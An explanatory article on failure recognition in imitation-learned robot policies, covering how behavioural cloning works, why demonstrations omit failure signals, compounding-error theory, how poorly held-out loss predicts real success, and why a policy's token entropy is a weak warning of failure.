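# Failure recognition in learned robot policies: why behavioural cloning cannot signal when it is about to fail

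## How behavioural cloning works and what counts as failure

Behavioural cloning trains a robot or a self-driving car to copy recorded human actions. It is the most basic form of imitation learning, in which a machine learns a skill from skilled demonstrations. A neural network called ALVINN, trained this way, steered a van in the late 1980s, and researchers have since taught robot arms to fold clothes, make coffee and assemble objects by imitation. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) credits large-scale learning from demonstration with the most compelling results so far in general-purpose robot manipulation. The training produces a policy, which is a learned function that turns the robot's observations into its next action or actions.

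In its bare form, a cloned policy outputs only movements. It has no output to indicate that the task is going badly, so a robot can keep making smooth, plausible movements after the task has gone wrong. Whether another component could warn of a failure in time depends partly on how the policy was trained and partly on what counts as a failure.

### From demonstration to policy

Suppose a robot arm has to learn to pick up a cup from a table and put it on a shelf. A person first does the task through the robot, usually by teleoperation, in which the person moves a "leader" arm by hand and the robot's arm follows. Meanwhile, a computer records the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the commands from the leader arm many times a second.

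*Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) uses 250 demonstrations for a two-armed robot, recorded at 30 frames a second. Each frame holds images from the wrist and head cameras, the joint states of both arms and the speed of the robot's base. The matching action comes from the position of the leader arm. Most demonstrations last about a minute and a half, so the full set has roughly 700,000 frames.

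Each frame gives one training pair, which consists of an observation and the action the person took at that moment. The rest is ordinary supervised learning, the technique behind software that labels photographs. A neural network receives the observation and outputs an action. The training program measures how far that action is from the person's and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference slightly. After many passes over the data, the outputs resemble the person's actions, at least for observations like the recorded ones.

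A fairly small dataset can be enough for a single task. In *TeleDex* (2026), a simple policy trained on 120 demonstrations of a simulated fruit-moving task succeeded in 16 of 20 test rollouts, or complete attempts at the task. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained its policies on 250 demonstrations for each simulated task and 100 for each task on a real robot. *DexRemo* (2026), a project on robot hands, used only 20 per task, and kept only demonstrations that succeeded without visible damage or unsafe contact. This filtering sensibly avoids teaching the robot to copy mistakes, but it also keeps failures out of the data. By contrast, 50 of the toilet-cleaning team's 250 demonstrations are corrections, in which an operator took over from a policy trained on the first 200.

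After training, the robot runs without the person. It takes a camera image, the policy computes an action, the motors carry it out, and the robot takes another image. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, points out that this loop makes a policy more than a replayed recording, since the arm can reach further left if the cup is further left than usual. But the policy's earlier actions also affect what it observes next, so small errors can compound.

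### Three kinds of policy

The simplest policy outputs one action at a time. The one in *TeleDex* consists of an image-processing network followed by a small network that predicts the control command, and it always gives the same command for the same observation. This causes problems when people demonstrate the task in more than one way. Suppose half the demonstrators reach around the left side of the cup and half around the right. A network trained to minimise its average squared error will predict a movement somewhere in between, which drives the arm into the cup even though both demonstrated movements were fine.

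A generative policy avoids the averaging by learning a distribution over possible actions and sampling from it, so the arm may go left on one run and right on another. Most such policies use diffusion or flow matching. To train a diffusion policy, engineers add random noise to a demonstrated movement and train the network to predict that noise, given the camera image. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until a usable movement remains. A flow-matching policy instead learns a direction of travel that carries a noise sample continuously towards a demonstrated movement. All of this is computed before the arm moves, so a "denoising step" is not a step of the task.

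A generative policy usually samples an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions produced all at once. The robot executes part of the chunk, takes a new observation and generates another. Agia describes 16 predicted actions, of which the robot executes 8, as the standard setting for diffusion policies. Some policies output chunks without sampling, so they are not generative in this sense. Chunk length matters for safety. The *DexRemo* policy predicts 100 steps and receives a new observation only every 50, so a cup that slips just after an observation keeps slipping for most of those 50 steps before the policy can respond.

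A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, already trained on large collections of images and text, and train it further on robot demonstrations covering many tasks. Well-known examples are RT-2, OpenVLA and π0. VLAs differ in how they output actions. OpenVLA produces one action at a time, while π0 generates chunks of actions by flow matching. One VLA can attempt many tasks, including some for which it has no demonstrations, but it fails much more often on those. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for VLAs, reports that success rates at the time reached 80 to 90% on tasks seen in training and dropped to between 30 and 60% on unseen ones.

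### Wrong actions, unfamiliar situations and failed rollouts

Closing the gripper two centimetres short of the cup is a wrong action, but it may not matter much. If the next camera image shows the cup still standing, the policy may try again and succeed. A right action doesn't guarantee the right result either, since the cup can slide out even when the gripper closes in exactly the right place. As Quartey notes, a command to close the gripper is not sufficient evidence that the robot is holding anything.

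An unfamiliar situation is different from a failure. Researchers call observations out-of-distribution when they are unlike the data on which the policy was trained, for example when there is a patterned cloth on the table or the cup is wider than any in the demonstrations. The policy may cope with the cloth, and it may also drop an ordinary cup on an ordinary table. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) therefore sorted their test rollouts by success or failure and by familiar or altered conditions, and found rollouts in all four groups. A useful warning score must be higher for a failure in familiar conditions than for a success in altered ones. The system in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) makes the same distinction. One component flags anything anomalous, and a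 vision-language model then discards the harmless cases.

A failing rollout is still in progress, so someone could intervene, but it is on course to fail, for instance because the arm is moving toward the shelf with nothing in its grip. A failed rollout has ended without the cup on the shelf. Agia defines policy failure in this second sense, as not meeting the task's success criterion by the time limit.

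This definition is convenient because each rollout needs only one yes-or-no label at the end, but it is crude. An arm fails if time runs out while it is lowering the cup onto the shelf, and succeeds if it chips the cup on the way but still shelves it. Agia ran into the second problem when collecting successful rollouts to define normal behaviour for his detectors. Some had succeeded in an unacceptable manner, for example with jittery movements, so he removed them by hand.

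### When a failure begins

Judging whether an alarm came in time requires knowing when the failure started. Failure onset is the first moment when the mistake is apparent or a human would need to take over. That moment is easy to find if the cup falls to the floor, but harder to find if the arm freezes above the cup, because the arm might recover in a second or stay there until the time limit.

Researchers have settled such cases in different ways:

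- In *SAFE*, annotators watched recordings of failed rollouts and marked when they would have taken over. For a frozen arm or repeated missed grasps, they placed the mark a few seconds after the arm got stuck or after a few retries. Where the robot seemed on track and simply ran out of time, onset was the end of the rollout.
- Huang and colleagues averaged the times given by three annotators, except for failures they had induced in simulation, which kept their original labels.
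- Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used a rule. Onset is the last time the robot drops the object, or the time by which a fixed share of successful rollouts had reached the phase that this one never reaches, whichever comes earlier.

In the cup example, suppose the rule's share is set at nine in ten for illustration. If nine in ten successful rollouts have lifted the cup off the table by second 12, and this arm never lifts it, then the failure began at second 12 under the rule. A human annotator who watched the gripper close on air might well choose second 8. Any claim that a detector raises an alarm "two seconds early" is subject to the same uncertainty about when the failure began.

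Onset also separates detection, where the alarm comes once the mistake has happened, from prediction, where it comes beforehand, while the cup is still in the gripper. Römer and colleagues use "prediction" more loosely, for forecasting the final outcome of a rollout from its course so far, so an alarm after a missed grasp still counts as a prediction if the time limit has not been reached. Huang and colleagues are stricter. They count a failure as detected only if the alarm comes at or after onset, and they report earlier alarms separately. In a replay of the failures their detector had caught, the alarm came on average 0.98 seconds after onset. That may be soon enough to stop an empty gripper on its way to a shelf, but a falling cup will have hit the floor by then.

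### Measuring an alarm

Suppose the arm makes 20 attempts at the cup task and 5 of them fail. A failure detector, meaning any component that raises an alarm when a rollout is failing or about to fail, gives these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed rollouts | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Successful rollouts | 3 | 12 | 15 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of failed rollouts on which the alarm sounds, here 4 of 5, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of successful rollouts on which the alarm sounds, here 3 of 15, or 20%. Precision is the share of alarms that sound on failed rollouts, here 4 of 7, or 57%.

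Precision depends heavily on how often the robot fails. If the arm improved until only 5 rollouts in 100 failed, the same detector would catch 4 of them and give false alarms on 19 of the 95 successes, so precision would drop to 17%. Published results also depend on the failure rate. The best detector of Huang and colleagues caught 95.6% of 320 failed rollouts and gave false alarms on 2.5% of 80 successful ones, which is 306 correct alarms and 2 false ones. But four-fifths of those rollouts were failures, and the researchers had deliberately caused 230 of the failures. The detector caught 87.8% of the 90 that occurred naturally. If one rollout in twenty failed, about a third of the alarms would be false, even at the 95.6% detection rate.

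Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms, so a single pair of rates describes only one threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. The 20 cup rollouts make 75 pairs of one failure and one success, and if the failed rollout scores higher in 60 of them, AUROC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *SAFE* uses the highest score reached at any point in a rollout as that rollout's score.

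None of these measures scores an early alarm higher than a late one. Römer and colleagues point out that a detector could score very well on accuracy by waiting until the final moment. Their proposed measure, timestep-wise accuracy, gives less credit for a caught failure the later the alarm comes. An alarm 30% of the way through the maximum time earns 0.7 of a point, and one at the end earns nothing.

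A worse problem with duration is that in many tests a successful rollout stops as soon as the cup is on the shelf, while a failed one runs to the time limit, so elapsed time alone can tell them apart. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a clock that received no sensor data. The clock was scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successes that pass without an alarm. On PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, it reached 0.971, against 0.712 for the detector of Römer and colleagues. On timestep-wise accuracy, however, the clock did not significantly outperform that detector on any of the five tasks. In a separate test with 816 new rollouts of one fixed policy, changing only the rule for when a rollout ends raised the clock's score from 0.500 to 0.965.

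The remedy is to compare rollouts over the same stretch of time. For one simulated benchmark, *SAFE* cut every rollout to the length of the shortest one for its task. Li and colleagues compared only rollouts still running at a given step, where a detector based only on elapsed time would rate them all the same and score 0.5, which is chance. The detector of Römer and colleagues still beat chance on block sorting and block stacking a quarter of the way through the maximum time, but on PushT it did not beat chance at any of the points checked.

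## What training on demonstrations leaves out

Behavioural cloning adjusts a policy until it gives high probability to the actions that people took in the recordings. It does so by minimising a single number, the loss:

L(π) = −(1/N) · Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

N is the number of recorded frames. For frame i, sᵢ is what the policy receives (camera images and joint positions), aᵢ is the action the person took, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the policy gives to that action. The frame adds about 0.1 to the sum if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

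The squared error described earlier is a special case of −log π. When a policy outputs a bell curve of fixed width around one predicted action, −log π equals the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions, apart from a scaling factor and a constant. Diffusion and flow-matching policies minimise a related error on noisy versions of the demonstrated movements.

The behavioural cloning loss does not depend on whether the task succeeded. It also can't be used to signal failure at run time, because calculating it requires a person's action, and the policy is then acting without a person.

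### The recordings do not define success

Suppose a café and a shop both want a robot to put cups on a shelf. The café only needs the cup on the shelf, while the shop also needs the handle to face outward. A demonstrator records 250 attempts and, out of habit, always leaves the handle facing outward, so the same recordings suit both places. Any given policy has the same loss on these recordings in both places, and training that starts from the same weights and uses the same random numbers produces the same policy.

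Suppose the robot shelves a cup with its handle to the wall. This counts as a success in the café and a failure in the shop, even though the policy received the same images, computed the same internal values and output the same movements in both places. An alarm calculated only from the policy and its recordings would therefore give the same result in both places and be wrong in one of them. The same problem arises with a chipped cup or a time limit if the demonstrations don't settle whether the chip or the limit matters.

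Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, has a quantity that does depend on success. A value function gives the total reward that a policy can expect from a given state onwards:

V(s) = expected sum of future rewards, starting from s and following π

If the robot receives a reward of 1 for a correctly shelved cup and 0 otherwise, V(s) is the probability of success. It might be 0.9 with the cup firmly in the gripper, 0.6 after a missed grasp that the arm can retry, and 0 once the cup has smashed. The café and the shop would reward a cup with its handle to the wall differently, so their value functions would differ even though the policy is the same.

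Behavioural cloning trains a policy without rewards. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, allow for a learner that never observes the true cost of its actions and instead minimises a substitute, its mismatch with an expert. Nobody has to define success, but the policy is left with no estimate of how likely it is to succeed. Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023), in *Asking for Help*, added a value function to a cloned door-opening policy, but first they needed rollouts labelled as successes or failures.

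### Nearly every demonstration succeeds

An engineer could give the network a second output that predicts whether the rollout will succeed, and train it on the 250 cup recordings. All 250 end in success, so a network that outputs "success" for every image would make no errors on that data, even though it would also output "success" for a photograph of a smashed cup.

Developers typically train VLAs on successful teleoperated demonstrations and discard the many failed attempts that occur during data collection, as Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) note in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*. This makes sense for plain cloning, because failed attempts are useful only when something marks them as failures. Otherwise, if a demonstrator drops the cup and the recording stays in the dataset, the loss rewards the policy for reproducing the drop.

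*Failing Forward* (2026) uses rollouts marked as successes or failures to train two action generators on top of one vision-language model, one only on the successes and the other only on the failures. At run time, the system steers its actions away from those the failure generator would produce.

Collecting the failures takes deliberate work. *WorldGuide* (2026) trains a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after an action. If such a model has seen only successes, it can predict that the cup will rise with the gripper even when the gripper has closed on air. The project therefore collects failures in two ways:

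- Disturbances in a simulator, such as noisy control, moved objects and scripted errors, produce coarse mistakes like knocked-over objects.
- Half-trained versions of the policy produce subtler ones, such as a grasp that just misses or a release that comes slightly too early.

The half-trained policies are valuable because their failures lie close to the boundary with success, where a small visual difference decides the outcome.

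Some demonstration sets include corrections, such as those the operators made in the toilet-cleaning data. These recordings can teach a policy how to get out of a bad position but not to report that it is in one, because the only training target for each frame is still the operator's next movement.

### Every observation produces an action

For a small robot arm, an action may consist of six numbers, one target position for each joint, including the gripper. Suppose the gripper has just closed around a cup. In every demonstration, the arm lifts next, so the policy outputs six numbers that raise the arm.

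Suppose the gripper has closed just short of the cup. The wrist camera shows the cup still on the table, so the image contains evidence of the mistake. But in the recordings, a closed gripper always held a cup, so a network can predict the demonstrator's lift from the position of the fingers alone. If it has learned to do that, it outputs the same six numbers and raises an empty gripper towards the shelf. A network that relies more on the image might lower the arm and try again. Neither network's output includes a message that the grasp failed.

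A policy that outputs probabilities has the same limitation. Its probabilities must add up to 1 across the available actions, so the robot carries one out even if every action would fail. Adding a "stop and ask for help" action wouldn't change this by itself. Training would push that action's probability towards zero everywhere, because no demonstrator chose it and any probability it received would be taken from the recorded actions.

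A stationary arm isn't a sign of failure either, because demonstrators normally pause before they start and while they line up a grasp.

### How one mistake leads to others

The training loss averages errors over states the demonstrator visited. Once the robot runs on its own, its actions can take it to states that appear in no recording. The developers of ALVINN, a driving system, ran into this problem in the 1980s. A human driver seldom strays far from the middle of the road, so the recordings contained little about how to steer back.

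Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the number of mistakes a cloned policy makes can grow with the square of the task's length. To see why, suppose a task has T steps, the demonstrator makes no mistakes, and the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits.

Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in the demonstrator's states and ε still applies. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε. After it, the robot may be somewhere unfamiliar, where training puts no limit on the errors. In the worst case every step from t to the end is wrong, which makes T − t + 1 wrong steps. Adding up the possibilities gives:

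expected cost ≤ εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

With an error probability of 0.001 and 100 steps, the limit is an average of about 5 wrong steps per rollout. If each mistake affected only one step, the average would be just 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps quadruples the limit to about 20, but only doubles the average without knock-on errors, to 0.2.

The mistakes behind the average are concentrated in a few rollouts. In this worst case, about 90% of the 100-step rollouts contain no mistakes, while the others go wrong on about half their steps on average. A policy can thus look nearly perfect on the demonstrator's states and work most of the time, yet fail badly in the remaining rollouts.

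Ross, Gordon and Bagnell give the bound slightly more loosely, as T²ε, and point out that some tasks do show quadratic growth. In an example by Kääriäinen, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training it always receives the correct previous item, but at run time it receives its own last prediction. With the same error probability and length as above, the formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, close to the limit of 5.

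In most robot tasks, many mistakes are recoverable. Ross and colleagues use u for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. For a gripper that is a centimetre off, u may be a few steps. For a cup pushed off the table, it is all the remaining steps. If a policy has error ε on the states that it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε, which grows in proportion to the task length T as long as u stays small. Ordinary cloning does not provide this ε, because it measures error only on states the demonstrator visited.

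### Collecting data where the policy goes

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell designed to fill this gap. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and cloning produces a first policy.
2. The policy runs, and a computer records the states it reaches, including those where it has gone off course.
3. The expert supplies the action they would have taken in each of those states.
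4. The new pairs join all the earlier data, and training produces a new policy from the whole set.
5. The cycle repeats, and the developers keep whichever policy does best in validation.

If the arm rises with an empty gripper, the expert might label those frames "open the gripper and go back down". The next policy is then trained on examples of what to do in that position. In early rounds the expert can share control: at each step, the robot carries out the expert's action with some probability and the policy's otherwise. This keeps a poor first policy from filling the dataset with states a better one would never reach.

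The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. After that many rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of about uTε plus a constant, where ε is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on all the states collected. The guarantee therefore depends on the expert's corrections being learnable.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In one, the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated how to steer around a track floating in space. Adding more laps of expert driving did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were very similar and showed little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 frames each.

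In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, a position it had no examples of. More expert data again did not help. DAgger's policies encountered these positions in later rounds and learned to get unstuck.

The method is harder to use with a person and a real car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues point out in *HG-DAgger* that it puts a partly trained policy in control during data collection, while the human expert has to supply steering commands that the car may not follow. People steer by reacting to how the vehicle responds, so their commands get worse when the response is delayed or missing.

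DAgger also trains the policy only to predict actions. It provides better actions for bad situations, but no label for whether the attempt will still succeed. A policy that has learned to reopen the gripper after a missed grasp may keep doing so until time runs out.

### What later theory changed

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and it is large partly because it counts every wrong step. If each rollout instead counts as one success or one failure, a mistake can add at most 1 to the total, however early it comes. The bound in the 100-step example then falls from about 5 to just under 0.1, the chance of making any mistake.

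Foster, Block and Misra (2024) went further in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showing that, under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations needed for a given level of performance doesn't grow with the length of the task. The result applies to cloning with the logarithmic loss given at the start of this section, when the total reward of a rollout stays within a fixed range. The set of policies that training can choose from must also be limited in complexity and include one that matches the expert. The intuition is that a longer demonstration gives a policy more chances to go wrong, but also provides more frames on which training can rule out a wrong policy.

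Both analyses require the policy to be able to match the expert's actions exactly. That is reasonable for a game controller with four buttons, but not for a joint position or a steering angle, which are continuous numbers. If the driver steered 12.00 degrees and the policy outputs 12.01, an exact-match rule counts that as a mistake. Under that rule the policy is wrong on practically every frame, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

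In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) measured how far off each action is and studied how that error grows. They proved that on some tasks, a policy can have a small error in the states the expert visits, but an error at run time that is larger by a factor proportional to at least 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps, until the error reaches a ceiling. 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

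These tasks look harmless because the physical system is stable both on its own, where the effect of a small push dies away, and under the expert's control. But the demonstrations don't reveal which of two possible systems the robot faces, and the expert's actions keep one stable but would destabilise the other. A learner that imitates the expert closely without knowing which system it faces therefore risks making small errors grow.

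The result holds for any method that learns only from the demonstrations and produces a "simple" policy. A simple policy responds smoothly to the current state alone, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. Many current robot policies are not simple in this sense. The theorem also shows only that such tasks exist, and shelving cups may not be one of them. In a simulation of one of these difficult systems, ordinary cloning with squared error drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions did better still.

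Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, worked out when two common practices prevent this exponential growth:

- Action chunks are enough if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. A robot arm often meets this condition, because a low-level controller keeps moving it towards the commanded position.
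- If the system isn't stable by itself, adding random noise to the expert's actions during data collection can help. The noise pushes the robot slightly off the usual path, so the recordings include the expert's corrections.

Neither practice needs DAgger's repeated rounds of expert labelling. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for unstable systems, any method that learns only from undisturbed expert demonstrations will have error that grows exponentially in some cases. Even when a robot arm is stable, the objects it handles may not be, since a cup that has tipped over won't right itself.

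### Low error on recordings, bad driving on the road

In the difficult tasks Simchowitz and colleagues describe, a developer who checked only the error on expert data would see nothing wrong. Developers face a similar problem in practice, because they usually test a policy by measuring its error on demonstrations kept out of training. This held-out error shows whether the policy has merely memorised its training data, but it covers only states that a demonstrator reached.

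In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested how well a network's steering error on recorded drives predicts its driving success. They trained 45 steering networks for the CARLA driving simulator and evaluated them at several points during training. They compared the networks' errors with how often they reached their destination in a town and weather absent from training. For the half with the lowest errors, the correlation between error on images from a single forward-facing camera and driving success had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

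Their detailed results include three networks with almost identical errors in the new town:

| Network | Mean squared steering error | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| One camera, no added noise | 0.0066 | 4% |
| No balancing of the training data | 0.0065 | 36% |
| Balanced training data | 0.0066 | 56% |

With 25 trips per test, these percentages are rough, but 1 completed trip and 14 are clearly different results.

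Codevilla and colleagues also compared two networks with similar errors on recorded drives. One completed most of its trips, while the other drove straight for a while and then crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Its predictions on the recordings included a large error in a turn. Such a brief error barely affects an average over hours of driving, but it can cause a crash.

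The error became more informative when the recordings covered situations away from the expert's path. Adding noise to the recorded driving raised the strength of the correlation from 0.39 to 0.54. Including images from two side cameras, angled 30 degrees left and right, raised it to 0.77. These images resemble what the car would see if it were pointing the wrong way, so the improvement suggests missing states were a large part of the problem.

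Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, found an even sharper mismatch between held-out error and success on a real robot arm, whose task was to pick up a green ball and drop it into a basket. He measured the errors of 82 trained networks on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared them with the results of 930 rollouts. The networks with the lowest held-out error were diffusion policies, but they succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. In 96% of their rollouts, the arm never left its rest position.

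Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. But the recordings begin with a short pause before the first movement. The correct action in those frames is to hold still, so a policy that never starts scores well on them. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success for matching networks rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. Poor lighting also contributed. The tests took place in dimmer light than the demonstrations, and the same networks started the arm in 2 of 50 rollouts in dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light.

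The comparison between types of policy isn't entirely fair, because Cowling scored the diffusion policies over 24 future steps and some others over 50 or 100, and errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts. Two VLAs, SmolVLA and π0.5, can be compared more fairly because both were scored over 50 steps and trained on 200 demonstrations. Their held-out errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of its rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Almost all of the difference came from rollouts in which SmolVLA never started moving. Among rollouts in which the robot moved, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% and π0.5 in 73%.

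Among SmolVLA rollouts in which the arm moved, networks with lower held-out error succeeded more often, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between error and success. These results come from one task on one arm, but they show that an evaluation on demonstrations can miss the most common failure altogether.

### Whether a cloned policy could learn to warn

The demonstrations discussed so far contain no requests for help. But a cloned policy can learn to output a warning if its demonstrations include them. For example, if the demonstrator presses a help button whenever a cup is hard to reach, cloning can teach the policy to press it in similar situations.

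The help button teaches the policy when the demonstrator would ask for help, which may differ from when the policy is likely to fail. A person may ask for help when a box hides the cup, even if the policy could manage by following a familiar movement. The same person picks up a glass cup without hesitation, but the policy may fail because the glass barely shows up in its camera images. The policy would then ask for help with the hidden cup and drop the glass one without asking.

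A person could provide labels by watching the policy run and pressing a button when it is about to fail. These labels would reflect the policy's own weaknesses, but they require rollouts of the policy, which ordinary demonstrations don't contain. They may also go out of date when retraining changes where the policy fails.

The recordings can still be used for one kind of warning without extra labels, because they show which situations the demonstrator covered. Cowling measured how far each of ten test positions of the ball was from the nearest position in the smallest training set, of 12 demonstrations. The two positions with the lowest success rates, 22% and 25%, were also the furthest away, at 60 and 38 millimetres. The position with the highest success rate, 45%, was 9 millimetres away. With only ten positions, this pattern could be a coincidence. It also disappeared among networks trained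 on 200 demonstrations, where every test position had a training example within about a centimetre. Many of those networks still failed, so distance from the training examples alone did not explain their failures.

The network may also encode more than it outputs. Its internal values may differ depending on whether the image shows the cup in the gripper or on the table, even if the resulting movements are the same. *SAFE* found such differences between failing and succeeding rollouts of VLAs, but needed rollouts labelled as successes or failures to build an alarm from them.

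The word "cannot" therefore applies to the policy on its own, which has no measure of success and was not trained to report trouble. A failure signal can be added by measuring how familiar the situation is or by checking whether several of the policy's predictions agree. Neither method requires a definition of success, so both would give the same alarm in the café and the shop for a cup with its handle to the wall. To tell those two cases apart, the robot needs labels from past outcomes or outside knowledge of the task, such as a rule about which way the handle should face.

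## Why the policy's own confidence is a poor warning

A cloned policy has no output that signals it is about to fail, but many policies compute numbers that look like confidence. OpenVLA builds each action from seven tokens, six for how the gripper moves and turns and one for whether it opens or closes. For each token, the network assigns a probability to each of 256 possible values, and the robot carries out the most likely one. A top probability of 0.95 looks like high confidence and 0.1 looks like low confidence, so an engineer could average the seven top probabilities and stop the robot when the average drops too low.

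Such an alarm would need almost no extra computation, because the policy computes the probabilities anyway. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that flow-matching policies don't naturally provide these probabilities. An engineer can instead sample several movements from such a policy and measure how far apart they are.

The usual measure of spread is entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

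The sum is over the possible actions, and entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 bits if one action has all the probability, 1 bit if two actions have half each, and 8 bits if all 256 values are equally likely. In a cloned policy, high entropy mainly reflects how much the demonstrators varied, rather than doubt.

### When entropy points the wrong way

Suppose a box stands between the arm and the cup. In 100 demonstrations, people steer around it on the left 50 times and on the right 50 times. The policy's average loss at this point is 1 bit if it gives each side a probability of 0.5, but 1.74 bits if it gives the left 0.9. Training therefore pushes the policy towards an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit, even though both routes are safe.

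Now suppose there is no box, and the cup stood on the same spot in all 100 demonstrations. The demonstrators always reached for that spot, so the policy gives this movement a probability of 0.99 and one alternative 0.01, an entropy of 0.08 bits. If the cup is then moved ten centimetres, and the network has learned to rely on the arm's starting position instead of the image, the policy produces the same movement with the same entropy, and the gripper misses the cup.

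An alarm set at 0.5 bits would stop the arm that is safely passing the box but not the one about to miss the cup. Changing the threshold would not help, because any threshold low enough to catch the miss would also stop the safe arm.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the uncertain action doesn't matter. While an arm moves with nothing in its gripper, the gripper can be open or closed. If the demonstrators opened and closed it at random, a policy that copies them perfectly gives each option a probability of 0.5, even in a rollout that is bound to succeed.

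### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The even split at the box is aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation in the data itself. If people kept choosing sides evenly, another thousand demonstrations would leave the entropy at 1 bit. The moved cup involves epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little relevant training data. Demonstrations with the cup in other places would reduce it. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße et al., 2026) describes a robot policy's epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about which actions the demonstrations imply in a given situation.

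Many different networks can fit the same demonstrations and still disagree about a cup in a new place. A single trained policy is just one of those networks, so its entropy leaves out the disagreement. The standard formula, which Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) use in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compares several policies trained on the same data:

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the policies' averaged probabilities − average of the policies' separate entropies

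Two such policies both give each side of the box a probability of 0.5. When the cup has moved, one might reach for the old spot and the other for the new spot, each with a probability of 1.

| | Entropy of the averaged probabilities | Average of the separate entropies | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box in the way | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Moved cup | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

With only one policy, the two quantities are equal, so their difference is always zero. Adding a second policy may not help, because both might reach for the old spot.

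Römer and colleagues tested how well different scores rank ten long simulated tasks by SmolVLA's success rate. The absolute rank correlation with success was 0.71 for a score based on disagreement between two policies, but only 0.10 for the entropy of SmolVLA's tokens.

Keller and colleagues add that a single network's entropy can still happen to rise where training data are scarce, because of how trained networks tend to behave away from their data. Only experiments can show whether it rises enough to warn of failures.

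### Token probabilities as failure signals

*SAFE* included such an experiment, with four simple scores as baselines for its own detector. The tests used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated household tasks, and two VLAs that output tokens: OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a version of π0 whose tokens encode short stretches of movement. The scores used either token probabilities or entropies, and took either the maximum or the average. Their AUROC was as follows:

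| Score | OpenVLA, seen tasks | OpenVLA, unseen tasks | π0-FAST, seen tasks | π0-FAST, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, probability | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Average, probability | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Maximum, entropy | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Average, entropy | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

For OpenVLA, all four scores perform close to chance. A value below 0.5, such as 0.44, means that failed rollouts looked slightly more confident than successful ones. The scores do somewhat better on π0-FAST, but even at 0.69, a failed rollout looks more confident than a successful one in almost a third of pairs.

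These scores are not trained on past outcomes, so the distinction between "seen" and "unseen" tasks matters little here. The gap between the columns comes mostly from which three of the ten tasks were drawn as unseen, averaged over three random draws. This gap gives a rough idea of how much the results vary from task to task.

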